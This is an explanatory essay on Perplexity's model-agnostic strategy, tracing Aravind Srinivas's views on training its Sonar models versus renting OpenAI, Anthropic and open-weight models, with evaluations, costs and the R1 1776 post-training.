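# Aravind Srinivas on Sonar and Perplexity's model-agnostic strategy

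## 2022 to 2023: from other companies' models to pplx-online

Perplexity is a San Francisco company that answers questions by searching the web and having a language model write a short summary with links to its sources. It trains its own search models, which it has called Sonar since 2024, and also sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its product is therefore model-agnostic, meaning Perplexity can replace the underlying model without changing the product. Aravind Srinivas, co-founder and chief executive, has publicly argued since early 2023 for both training its own models and offering those of other companies, though not always for the same reasons.

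Srinivas earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. In early 2024 he said on *The Aarthi & Sriram Show* that a 2018 internship at OpenAI had turned him towards generative models, and that he then interned at DeepMind. He later worked as a researcher at OpenAI for about a year, and in 2022 he founded the search company Perplexity with Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski.

The first public product, Perplexity Ask, came out in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT. About two months later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *In Search of Truth w/ Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity AI*, Srinivas described it as Google and GPT-3.5 put together. It took the top few search results, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a three-sentence summary that cited them. In autumn 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Gunning for Google with Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas*, he told a different origin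 story. A new engineer had asked for health insurance, the company's GPT-3.5 Slack bot made up answers about it, and the team connected the bot to Microsoft's Bing. The two accounts name different search engines, perhaps because they describe different prototypes, but in both, other companies owned the model and the search engine.

### From a question to a cited answer

Ordinary language models struggle with questions about recent events, such as last night's Warriors score, an example McKay gives in *Perplexity Unveils Two New Online LLMs for Up-To-Date, Accurate Answers*. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. That collection ends at some date, and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) contain nothing about later events. For a long time, GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021.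 In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 in April 2023 on 125 questions with fast-changing answers, and it got 4% of them right.

Post-training is further training of an existing model, called the base model, using worked examples or rewards to make it good at particular tasks. A company can do this without paying for pre-training because Meta, the French start-up Mistral and others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Post-training can make a model better at handling questions about sport, but it is a poor way to supply each day's new scores.

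Retrieval-augmented generation addresses the date problem by fetching relevant documents and having the model answer from them. For the Warriors question, the software sends the query to a search engine, which looks it up in an index of pages collected by a crawler and ranks the matches. This morning's match report has to rank above thousands of older, better-known pages about the team. The software then puts excerpts from the top pages into the prompt beside the question. The model uses them to identify last night's game, then writes the score in a sentence and attaches the link. The version that Vu and colleagues built labels each excerpt with its source, date and title, and places the newest closest to the question.

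Retrieving the excerpts depends on the index. If the crawler last visited the sports pages yesterday afternoon, no model can recover the score. Reading the excerpts and writing the answer depend on the model, and a weak one may pick the wrong game even when given the right page. *FreshLLMs* gives a rough estimate of how much each part matters. Going from one excerpt to fifteen raised GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions of all kinds from 61.4% to 77.6%. With five excerpts each, GPT-4 scored 70.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.0%. More evidence and a better model therefore each added about fifteen points.

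Srinivas divided the work in much the same way in early 2023. He said that good ranking and good excerpts let a company get by with "a reasonably bad LLM", while a great model can partly make up for bad ranking. He also dismissed the idea that storing the whole web in a form a model can search would be enough, because a search engine also has to weigh signals such as how recent a page is and whether the query concerns news.

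Outside researchers tested Perplexity while it still ran on GPT-3.5 and Bing. In the April 2023 test, it correctly answered 52.2% of all questions and 38.4% of those with fast-changing answers, where it far outscored GPT-3.5 alone. The researchers' own method, which gave GPT-3.5 a prompt filled with Google results, scored 56.0% overall. They were comparing their own work with a rival's, but the narrow gap suggests that a competitor could reproduce much of Perplexity's early accuracy with a good prompt. Perplexity's score rose by 14 points when graders ignored errors outside the main answer, which means many of its correct answers came with false or outdated details.

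Perplexity's citations were also imperfect. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) ran 1,450 queries through four such products, including Perplexity, in February and March 2023. Citations fully supported 68.7% of Perplexity's statements, compared with an average of 51.5% across the four products, and 72.7% of Perplexity's citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

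### Why train a model at all

In February 2023 Srinivas seemed to argue against training models. He said users did not mind whether an answer came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity itself: "Nobody cares. They just want the answer." Some potential recruits did care, he said, and so did investors, who wanted to see a technical barrier to competitors, but he did not think either group was a good reason to train a model. He described start-ups that raised tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, committed 80% of it to computing, and matched GPT-3 only when OpenAI was already selling its successor.

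Srinivas saw cost as the one good reason for Perplexity to train its own models. Perplexity paid OpenAI a fee for every answer, the product was free, and the bill would grow with the number of searches. Training its own models would let the company control the whole system and reduce the cost through engineering. He added that Perplexity was already "silently" sending some queries to its own models. But he said a company should never serve a bad model to save money, because users would leave.

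In an undated Microsoft customer story, which its contents suggest is from 2023, Srinivas argues more warmly for using other companies' models. He says a start-up should not rent processors and train a model for a job that GPT-3.5 can do from plain English instructions. Microsoft sold Perplexity its access to OpenAI's models and had given it credits, so the story was unlikely to include his complaints about the price. The advice is consistent with what he was saying elsewhere.

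By the autumn, Perplexity was serving millions of queries a day, six or seven times as many as at the first interview. It had 25 to 30 staff and spent more on computing than on people. Srinivas gave an example of how post-training could save money. Copilot, the product's more thorough search mode, used a model called a router to direct the steps of a search. Perplexity had replaced GPT-4 in that role with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (fine-tuning is post-training on examples), and the saving let it give free users more searches. The cheaper model was still OpenAI's. For harder queries, he said, "you clearly need GPT-4".

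By then Perplexity was motivated by independence as well as cost. Srinivas said it used several companies' search services, could survive if any one of them cut it off, and was building its own index. The interview's host, Nathan Labenz, described this and Perplexity's work on its own language models as a drive for self-sufficiency before the large firms cut off access. But Srinivas himself tied independence mainly to search, and predicted that language models would become a commodity, with many companies owning good ones. He expected the advantage would then go to whoever held the best data, which for Perplexity might mean the best one to ten billion of the web's trillion pages.

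This is in tension with his claim in February that stronger models would make a great index less necessary and so shrink Google's lead. Both can be true, since a company may no longer need Google's index and still need a better one than its other rivals have. But his emphasis had plainly changed, and it is odd to start making models if they are a commodity. The argument works only if Perplexity's own models were to be cheap and specialised, as the ones it released that November were.

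Podcast episode notes from this period are a poor guide to his views. The autumn interview has a chapter title about training one's own models as the only viable long-term option. Unsupervised Learning's December episode, *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas on the future of Search* (2023), has a chapter title about not wasting time building models. Both titles are the podcasts' wording, not quotations from him.

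### pplx-7b-online and pplx-70b-online

Perplexity built the smaller of its two November models on Mistral's mistral-7b (7 billion parameters) and the larger on Meta's llama2-70b (70 billion). It fine-tuned both to give helpful, factually accurate and up-to-date answers. McKay credits the training examples to in-house contractors, while The Decoder's *Perplexity AI's API and online LLMs with up-to-date information go public* credits them to in-house data engineers. Both describe the training sets only as diverse and high-quality.

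Fine-tuning shaped how the models answered, but current facts, such as the score of last night's Warriors game, still had to be supplied in the prompt. According to the company's announcement, quoted by VentureBeat, Perplexity's own crawler and index now provided the web excerpts, or "snippets", and its ranking favoured good sites that weren't optimised for search engines. Srinivas wrote on X that these were the first live models available to developers with "no knowledge cutoff". The service could draw on current information, but Llama 2's training data ended at a fixed date, so without the snippets pplx-70b-online could provide no more information about the game than its base model.

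Perplexity sold access to its web-connected models through an API, the interface by which other companies' software calls a model. ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat could already browse the web, but their makers did not offer browsing through an API. Perplexity moved its API from beta to general release and charged by use. Subscribers to its Pro plan, at $20 a month or $200 a year, got $5 of API credit each month. Anyone could try the models free on the Perplexity Labs site, and commercial customers had to write to the company for terms. The base models were open-weight, but LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists both of Perplexity's versions as proprietary.

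Perplexity also continued to rent other companies' models. Pro subscribers could choose GPT-4 or Claude 2, and that same November AWS, Amazon's cloud business, presented Perplexity as a customer that rented Claude 2 and trained open models on AWS's machines. Willison (2024) wrote in January that Perplexity used Mistral and Llama variants "rather than continuing to depend on OpenAI". Perplexity was moving in that direction but had not yet fully ended its dependence on OpenAI.

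### The company's evaluation

To support the release, Perplexity paid contractors to compare its models with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. The contractors saw a prompt and the competing answers in random order, then chose the better answer on helpfulness, factuality, freshness and overall. Perplexity turned these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two scores predicts how often the higher-rated model wins. On the usual scale, a model rated 200 points higher wins about three times in four.

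McKay reports the freshness scores below. The ratings beside them come from Chatbot Arena, a public site run by the research group LMSYS where users compare answers from competing models. The two columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Freshness, Perplexity's raters | General chat, LMSYS, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-7b-online | 1100.6 | 1016 |
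| pplx-70b-online | 1099.6 | 1080 |
| GPT-3.5 | 879.3 | 1112 |
| Llama 2 70B | 920.3 | 1069 |

On freshness, then, raters would prefer either Perplexity model to GPT-3.5 in roughly 78% of comparisons. Press accounts agree that Perplexity also won on factuality, but they disagree on helpfulness. VentureBeat reported that GPT-3.5 was ahead, while The Decoder reported that Perplexity won on every criterion. VentureBeat is probably right, because McKay didn't list helpfulness among the wins, and the company said in its summary that its models "match and even outperform" the others on "Perplexity-related use cases".

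A seller's test can show that the product does what the seller designed it to do on the sort of question its customers ask. Here the design nearly guaranteed the freshness result, because Perplexity's models had live search results and their rivals had none. The two Perplexity models scored equally even though one had ten times as many parameters, which is what one would expect if the search snippets determined the scores. Perplexity would have had to give the same snippets to the original base models to measure the effect of its fine-tuning. It would also have had to compare its new models with GPT-3.5 *with* search, roughly its own earlier product, to show that it could stop relying on other companies' models. The test also left out GPT-4 and Claude 2, which Perplexity's paying customers could choose.

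Perplexity's models lost most of their advantage in the Arena ratings, which the company did not run itself. On 7 December, after about 1,500 votes, pplx-70b-online was 32 points below GPT-3.5 and 11 above Llama 2's chat version. The smaller model, with about 1,000 votes, again trailed the larger one, this time by 64 points. It also rated below Zephyr and OpenChat, which other groups had made by fine-tuning the same Mistral model. LMSYS called the results preliminary, and its users ask for stories, role-play and programming help, for which recent news is little use. Within those limits, Perplexity had a cheap model that did well when the answer was in recent web pages, but no evidence yet that it could do without GPT-4 for other questions.

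## 2024: Sonar and the case for using any model

By June 2024 Perplexity had renamed its own models Sonar and was building them on Meta's newer Llama 3. That month Srinivas told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Perplexity had post-trained Llama 3 "to be very good at a few skills" (*Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*). He named summarising, citing sources, keeping track of context and handling longer prompts, all of which a model needs to write from search results. Pro subscribers could choose Sonar Large or other companies' models, including GPT-4o and two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models.

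In *Perplexity*, a profile of the company for the investment firm Contrary, Hill and Segal date Sonar's launch to February 2025. But the name was already on the menu that Fridman read out eight months earlier. The 2025 release was a later version, built on Llama 3.3.

Srinivas said Sonar was faster than GPT-4o or the Claude models because Perplexity ran it itself. How fast an answer feels depends on how long the first word takes and how quickly the rest follows. Perplexity's engineers could improve both for Sonar, even rewriting the low-level programs that run on the processors, and they did some of this work with Nvidia, an investor in the company. With GPT-4o, they had to wait for OpenAI to improve its service. Srinivas cared about the slowest answers as well as the typical ones. If an answer passes through ten components and each is slow one time in a hundred, nearly one answer in ten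 will be slow, and Perplexity can fix only the components it runs.

He said Sonar still trailed GPT-4o on "finer queries that require more reasoning", though he expected further post-training to help. He offered no test results for either comparison, but both are plausible. A model can give last night's Warriors score in one sentence from one good excerpt. Working out whether the team plays better without its star, after adjusting for the strength of its opponents, requires several sources and some inference, and a subscriber in mid-2024 would have done better to choose GPT-4o for that kind of question.

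### "We don't care"

Fridman asked whether Srinivas hoped Sonar would become the dominant or default model. "We don't care," Srinivas replied, but added that Perplexity would work towards it.

Srinivas's argument starts from his 2023 claim that users just want the answer, whoever made the model. Perplexity should therefore use whichever model gives the best answer. That model may come from a different company next year, so the product has to work well with any of them, and one model's quirks should not affect it. Perplexity then doesn't have to own the weights. It can post-train somebody else's base model or rent a closed one, and the user need not notice the difference.

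Srinivas denied that this amounted to taking models off the shelf. He said Perplexity customised every model for the product, whether or not it owned the weights. Customising a closed model mostly means changing the instructions and excerpts in the prompt. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune some models, as Perplexity had done with GPT-3.5 in 2023.

He also had a technical reason for treating the model as one part among several. As in 2023, he divided the work between the model and the index. A smarter model from any company will misread fewer excerpts, but Perplexity still has to keep those excerpts current and detailed, without making the useful line hard to find. Someone using Google gets annoyed if the right link isn't in the first three or four results, while a model can find it in ninth or tenth place. Perplexity can therefore choose between spending on the model and spending on retrieval.

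The weak point is the claim that users don't care which model they use. Perplexity's paid plan offered a choice of models by name, which suggests that some customers had a preference. The claim probably holds for most free users but not for some paying ones. Supporting many models also means that engineers must test and adjust the product for each new one. OpenAI can design ChatGPT and its model together, and can rely on abilities that only its own model has.

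### Why not train a frontier model

Srinivas acknowledged the importance of pre-training to frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that post-training has little effect unless the base model already has enough common sense, and that the same kind of post-training made ChatGPT much better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. But he argued that a company of Perplexity's size should leave the cost of pre-training to others.

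The most obvious reason was money. Srinivas had recently polled his followers on which company would first build a data centre with the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 processors, and the options were among the richest firms in the industry. Asked whether whoever had the largest computer would win, he said things seemed to be heading that way for frontier models.

Perplexity's spending decisions were much smaller. Srinivas said that as its users multiplied, the company could either spend another $10 million or $20 million on processors or pay a model provider another $5 million to $10 million for capacity. These round figures were for serving answers, which costs far less than pre-training a frontier model. "Buying" processors seems to have included reserving them from a cloud company, since he said that even Perplexity's own models ran in the cloud. He thought building a data centre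 would be very inefficient at that stage, and that the balance between buying processors and paying a model provider kept changing.

The venture capitalist Harry Stebbings asked him similar questions the same month, in 20VC's *Perplexity's Aravind Srinivas on Will Foundation Models Commoditise* (2024). According to an unsigned summary under the same title, Srinivas said that Microsoft generated about $330 million of free cash flow a day, so a start-up could not hope to compete on capital. At that rate, Microsoft generated enough cash to cover the larger of Perplexity's two processor budgets in about an hour and a half.

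Srinivas also believed that larger models trained on more text were still improving, but only where a laboratory took extreme care over its data, network design and training recipe. He thought only three or four laboratories did this well. He didn't think pre-training a smaller model for one field would avoid the problem. He considered Bloomberg's finance model a flawed bet, because the most useful abilities of language models come from training on very varied text. He made an exception for code, because there is enough of it to support a specialist model. Sonar is consistent with this view, since it got its general abilities from Meta's broad pre-training and Perplexity made it a specialist afterwards.

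Srinivas also hoped that frontier pre-training might become less necessary. He compared it to a closed-book exam, for which the model has to memorise everything, and said he would prefer a system that worked like an open-book exam. If a small model could learn to reason without storing so many facts, it could look them up, and its maker would not need a giant cluster of processors. He pointed to Microsoft's small language models, which researchers trained on text chosen to teach reasoning, some of it produced with GPT-4. He valued open-weight models partly because other companies could build on them for experiments of this kind.

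Perplexity would gain more than most from such a breakthrough, since it already had the search engine that supplies the facts. But Srinivas admitted that nobody knew exactly which text models learn to reason from, and that models kept getting better at reasoning as their makers added more data of every kind. Reasoning also can't be completely separated from factual knowledge. For example, a model needs a fair amount of basketball knowledge to recognize that a page about a pre-season friendly is the wrong source for a league result.

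### Who gains when models become commodities

Models become commodities when they are interchangeable and buyers choose between them mainly on price. On *The Aarthi & Sriram Show* in early 2024, one of the hosts asked how Perplexity would avoid becoming a commodity as the models it used improved. Srinivas repeated his 2023 prediction that models would become commodities, but added that products would not. He said an open model of GPT-4's quality was inevitable and would come very soon. He thought GPT-4, or something marginally better, had already more or less solved answering questions in a conversation. The remaining errors, he argued, were rare and varied, so only a company with many users would see enough of them to correct its models and its index.

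He allowed for one exception, an "AGI like model" that was close to artificial general intelligence and far beyond the rest. He thought people would use it as an agent to do long tasks on their behalf, and said Perplexity was "not in that market, actually". Perplexity entered that market in July 2025 with Comet, a browser that can do tasks such as booking a restaurant.

In his 20VC interview in June, Srinivas said that models of GPT-3.5's class had become commodities but those of GPT-4's class had not, and that only four or five companies were really competing at the frontier. 20VC's notes on the episode refer to his belief that the second tier would commoditize, and its episode page says he expected two companies to win. Companies that build applications on other companies' models would gain most, because they can buy whichever model is cheapest for the job, combine it with their own data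 and design, and keep the customer.

A smaller company that trained its own frontier base model, by contrast, would spend most of its capital on something that four or five richer companies also sell, and a competitor's next release could make the model obsolete before it had earned the money back. Srinivas advised such companies to do post-training and build products, and said they would benefit whether or not models became commodities. The benefit is doubtful if models do not become commodities, because the supplier of the best model could then charge application companies a great deal to rent it.

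Srinivas told Stebbings that current models reasoned about as well as a median high-school student, and that the next big advance would come from models that improve by working on their own reasoning, not from size alone. He explained one such method, STaR, to Fridman. The model attempts a set of questions with known answers and writes out its reasoning. Researchers keep the explanations that led to correct answers. Where the model failed, they show it the right answer and ask for an explanation that leads to it. They then train the model on all these explanations and repeat with harder questions.

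Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, but for a question such as where the stock market will be next quarter, nobody knows the right answer in time to train on it. Srinivas said it was a good bet that skill in mathematics and code would carry over to other tasks, but that nobody had yet shown it.

Such research is expensive because each experiment requires the model to produce huge numbers of attempts. He therefore thought that only four or five laboratories could afford it, and Recall's *Aravind Srinivas* (2024), another summary of the 20VC interview, also reports that he named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely to succeed. The resulting models might also be expensive to use. He described to Fridman a hypothetical customer paying $10 million for a model to spend a long time on drug design. He told Stebbings that $20-a-month subscriptions would no longer work for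 the best reasoning models, and that whoever succeeded first might dominate the field.

A market that one company dominates is the opposite of a commodity market. The two forecasts can both be right only if older models become cheap while the newest stay scarce and expensive, which seems to be what he meant. How good this would be for Perplexity depends on how many of its users' questions need the newest model, and in 2024 he thought few did.

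### The wrapper objection

Critics called Perplexity a wrapper, a thin layer of software around somebody else's model. The serious objection is about supply, because OpenAI sold models to Perplexity while competing with it for the same users. Chris Lu, co-founder of the writing-software company Copy.ai, calls this arrangement a "frenemy relationship" in Sacra's *Product layer becomes AI battleground*. Hill and Segal report that by August 2024, free and paying ChatGPT users could have it browse the web and ask it for links to its sources.

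Perplexity was exposed to a rise in model prices in 2024, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI powered many of its answers. Muppidi reports in *For Google Challenger Perplexity, Growth Comes at a High Cost* that it had $34 million of revenue that year and burned about $65 million in cash. The Information puts its spending on models, Amazon's cloud and other web services at $57 million or more. Hill and Segal cite reports that $15 million to $20 million went to OpenAI alone, which would be roughly half of revenue. If OpenAI had doubled its prices and Perplexity had not changed its usage, the increase would have taken most of the remaining revenue. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, so the increase would not have raised ChatGPT's costs.

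Perplexity was also serving many people who paid nothing. It reported a gross margin of 60%, but according to The Deep Dive (2025), the margin would have been negative if it had counted the cost of free and trial users as a cost of revenue.

A supplier could also withdraw access, and Perplexity had already faced something similar with Bird SQL, an early product that let people search Twitter in plain English. In February 2023 Twitter announced the end of free access to its data, and the team turned to general web search.

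Changing model suppliers protects Perplexity only partly, because the other suppliers are competitors too. Google makes Gemini and owns the dominant search engine, and any model company can add web search to its chatbot. If users care only about the answer, as Srinivas assumes, they also have no particular reason to stay with Perplexity once ChatGPT gives them one just as good.

### How far search answers the objection

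Srinivas brought up wrappers himself while explaining to Fridman how search works. He said people talk about wrappers and competing models, but search takes an "insane amount of domain knowledge", and a good index with good ranking takes a long time to build.

The details support him. A crawler must choose which pages to visit and how often, run the code that displays text on modern pages, and follow each site's rules about what it may read. Other software then extracts the useful text and prepares it for ranking. One old ranking method, TF-IDF, multiplies how often a search word appears on a page by a measure of how rare the word is across the index. In an index of a million pages, a word found on a thousand of them gets a rarity weight of log(1,000,000/1,000), which is 3 in base 10, while a word found on every page gets log 1, or zero.

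BM25 refines this method by giving less and less credit for repetition and adjusting for page length. Srinivas said it still beat most embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings are close together. A single list can't easily capture everything a page might be relevant to, such as a person, an event or a more general idea. Perplexity therefore needed to combine several methods with signals such as a site's authority and a page's age, and the right weights depend on the question.

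This is a fair answer to the charge that anyone could copy the product in a weekend. On *The Aarthi & Sriram Show* he went further, saying that the best engineers at Google, OpenAI and Meta had failed to make a chatbot as fast and accurate as Perplexity. He offered no test. Vu and colleagues had narrowly beaten Perplexity in 2023 using Google's results, which supports his view that search is the hard part but is awkward for him because Google and Microsoft each already own a good index.

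Perplexity did not fully own its index either. It had its own crawler, but Hill and Segal say it also paid the browser company Brave for access to Brave's index and depended on that access. By October 2025, Perplexity's models were tied for second and ninth in the search rankings of LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. The top-ranked model came from xAI, and Perplexity was selling its subscribers access to xAI's Grok 4.

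Sonar and the use of several suppliers protected Perplexity in case OpenAI raised its prices or closed Perplexity's account, which even a perfect index could not prevent. Sonar limited what OpenAI could charge for ordinary questions, since Perplexity could move them to a model it ran itself. Perplexity also told investors that open models gave it a cost advantage. If Meta stopped releasing new Llama models, Perplexity would still have the weights it had already downloaded. For the harder questions on which Sonar trailed GPT-4o, only competition among the frontier laboratories limited prices.

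Perplexity later made its access to models more secure by contract. In January 2026, according to Sacra, it signed a three-year, $750 million deal with Microsoft for access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Chinese open-weight models. That is about $250 million a year, more than four times the minimum that The Information reports it spent on models and web services in 2024. Microsoft also owns Bing, a competing search engine.

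## January 2025 to April 2026: cheap reasoning models and a bet on post-training

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Srinivas had argued in 2024 that only four or five labs could afford to develop such models. He now wrote on X that India "fell into the same trap I did while running Perplexity", and continued, "Thinking models are going to cost a shit ton of money to train." Business Today's *‘Ready to invest $1mn personally...’* (2025) reported the post on 22 January, and Entrepreneur gives the same wording.

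The trap in the second sentence is thinking that models would cost too much. "Thinking models" can also mean reasoning models like R1, but the rest of the post makes sense only if "thinking" is read as a verb. Srinivas wanted India to achieve an "ISRO-like" feat in AI, referring to the Indian space agency, which he said Elon Musk admired for getting things done without spending much. He thought DeepSeek's recent results made something similar possible.

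He was disagreeing with Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys. In October 2024, Nilekani had advised Indian start-ups to build applications and leave large language models to "the big boys" in Silicon Valley. In December he added that a country with $50 billion to spend should put it into computing and infrastructure. Nilekani's advice was very close to what Srinivas had been telling small companies.

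Srinivas had put his own version most bluntly in an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2025) published in June 2025. The interview seems to date from late 2024, since the host mentions that Perplexity had announced its first advertising that week. Srinivas said that a company should "either raise $10 billion" or not train foundation models at all, and pointed to start-ups that had tried and no longer existed. He also said that the price of using other companies' models through APIs was halving every four months, and expected it to fall by a factor of 10 to 100 over another year or two if that continued. Halving every four months would cut prices by a factor of 8 after one year and 64 after two, which roughly matches his forecast.

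DeepSeek weakened the first half of Srinivas's argument against pre-training a model and strengthened the second. If a company could train a competitive reasoning model cheaply, it no longer needed $10 billion to compete. But DeepSeek also gave its model away, which made owning one less valuable. A start-up that copied DeepSeek's methods would have ended up with something its customers could already download.

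R1 also counted against a forecast Srinivas made in June 2024, that whoever first got models to improve by working on their own reasoning might dominate the field. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, and R1 arrived as a serious open-weight competitor about four months later. That fits his other forecast, that models would become commodities, much better.

Srinivas had changed his mind about what training costs, but he kept Perplexity's strategy the same, and the company did not start pre-training. Instead, he offered a qualified Indian team five hours a week and $1 million of his own money, a ten-thousandth of the sum he had named at Stanford. The team would have to release its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. He said he was in no position to run an Indian DeepSeek himself. He urged India to "build muscle" by training its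 own models rather than only reusing open ones, while Perplexity went on reusing them. These positions are compatible because a country benefits from having engineers who can train models even if the models earn nothing, while a company's investors may not.

### A faster Sonar

On 11 February 2025 Perplexity gave Pro subscribers a new version of Sonar, built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The Decoder reports that the previous version used Llama 3.1, and that Perplexity trained the new one further to make its answers more factually accurate and easier to read. Cerebras (2025), whose chips ran the model, announced the launch as a partnership.

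Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which most chipmakers cut into many small processors. To write each token (a word or part of a word), the hardware has to read the model's parameters, and much of the delay comes from moving them between memory and processor. A wafer-sized chip can keep far more of them near its processors. Sonar ran at 1,200 tokens per second, so an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, took a third of a second to write. At a tenth of that speed, it would have taken more than three seconds.

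Cerebras's chips sped up only the writing of answers, not the work of searching the index, ranking pages and picking out excerpts. The arrangement still illustrates a point Srinivas made in 2024 about running one's own model. Perplexity could choose whichever chipmaker ran Llama fastest because it had the model's weights, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-4o.

Perplexity also reported results from A/B tests, which compare how different users react to different versions of a product. It said users were more satisfied with Sonar than with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and about as satisfied as with the full GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a fraction of the cost. Eight months earlier Srinivas had admitted that Sonar trailed GPT-4o on questions that needed more reasoning.

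These tests are better evidence than the company's 2023 evaluation, in which only Perplexity's models had search results, because users were asking real questions in the product. But satisfaction is a loose measure of quality. Someone who asks for last night's Warriors score will be happy with any model that copies it correctly from the page, and happier if the answer comes quickly. Easy questions like this can hide a real difference between models on the few hard ones, and users may not notice when a well-written answer is wrong. The result was still valuable to Perplexity because it suggested that the company could move much of its ordinary traffic to a cheap model without annoying people.

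### R1 1776

A week later, on 18 February, Perplexity released a modified version of DeepSeek's R1. When asked about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, the original avoided the question or gave the official answer. Perplexity's AI team wrote, in a passage quoted by eWeek, that it was "not able to make use of R1's powerful reasoning capabilities" without fixing this first. The company named its version R1 1776, after the year of American independence, to signal a commitment to freedom of information.

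The problem went beyond questions about politics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan. A model that won't discuss an invasion can't answer that question. Search results don't fully solve this, because the model may ignore or soften the information in them.

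*R1 1776* (There's AI For That) describes the method. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected about 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages. It then post-trained R1 on answers to such prompts, along with valid written reasoning for each answer. The reasoning matters because Perplexity was using R1 for its ability to work through a problem before answering, and training it on answers alone might have taught it to skip that step.

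Perplexity had to check whether the model now answered and whether it could still reason. Its *R1 1776* model card describes testing the model's answers on a separate set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. On reasoning, *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the two versions on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), DROP (reading), and MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (mathematics). It concludes that the extra training widened the model's range of subjects without degrading overall performance.

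On Hugging Face, where Perplexity published the weights, one user complained that the company had "uncensored" the model by adding biased content about China, and also opened a thread reporting an ethical issue. One user's complaint is weak evidence, but it points to a gap in the evaluation. Perplexity called the new model "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but its test on sensitive topics measured evasion. A model that gave direct but one-sided answers to every question about Taiwan would do well on such a test. To support its claim, Perplexity would have needed judges with different political views, or questions with checkable answers, and a comparison of the errors each model made.

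Within a month of R1's release, Perplexity had changed the model's behaviour on a few hundred topics, apparently with little loss of its other abilities, and put it on sale through the Sonar API. It did this without paying for pre-training or for research on reasoning. It could not have done the same with a closed model. OpenAI might let a customer fine-tune one of its models, but it would still decide which changes to allow.

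### Was pre-training coming to an end?

Srinivas reportedly went further in 2025, saying that general pre-training "is definitely coming to an end". He may have meant that laboratories had little more to gain from it, or only that most companies no longer had a reason to do it themselves. The second reading follows easily from what he had said at Stanford, where he described the opportunity as taking other companies' models and post-training them to summarise, cite and format answers. The first is a prediction about the technology, which can be tested with data that OpenAI published in November 2026.

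Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave log-perplexity figures for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure is much older than the company that shares its name. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one gives the model some text, looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

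log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models, which means the typical probability (a geometric average) they assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. An improvement therefore has to come from pre-training, which makes the measure well suited to this question. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's own curve, which also falls over time.

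The timing of the fall favours Srinivas more than its overall size does. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Nearly all of OpenAI's other progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

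OpenAI's models in 2025 gave good reason to think that gains from pre-training were running out. The large improvement began with GPT-5.3, in 2026. If Srinivas meant that base models would stop getting much better, he was fairly accurate about the recent past but wrong about the following year. Raschka, who argued in 2025 that pre-training was not plateauing, says it had merely become boring while reasoning and agents got the attention.

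The curve may not be reliable. OpenAI measured all 13 models on text held out from its own codebase, so the figures show how well the models predict code, and the company admits that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens contain more text to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress and made the flat stretch look flatter. If so, there was less reason to announce the end of pre-training in 2025. For a similar reason, Davidmanheim (2026) warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* against comparing OpenAI's figures with those of Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word.

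None of this makes it likely that the 2026 improvement is an illusion, especially since OpenAI's models also got much better at actual tasks. Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he says he does not know what they will be. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so at about this point a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of one half. He is extrapolating from recent progress, and he made the prediction while proposing that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can monitor their models better. Developers may agree to slow down, but that would be a different reason for pre-training to stop.

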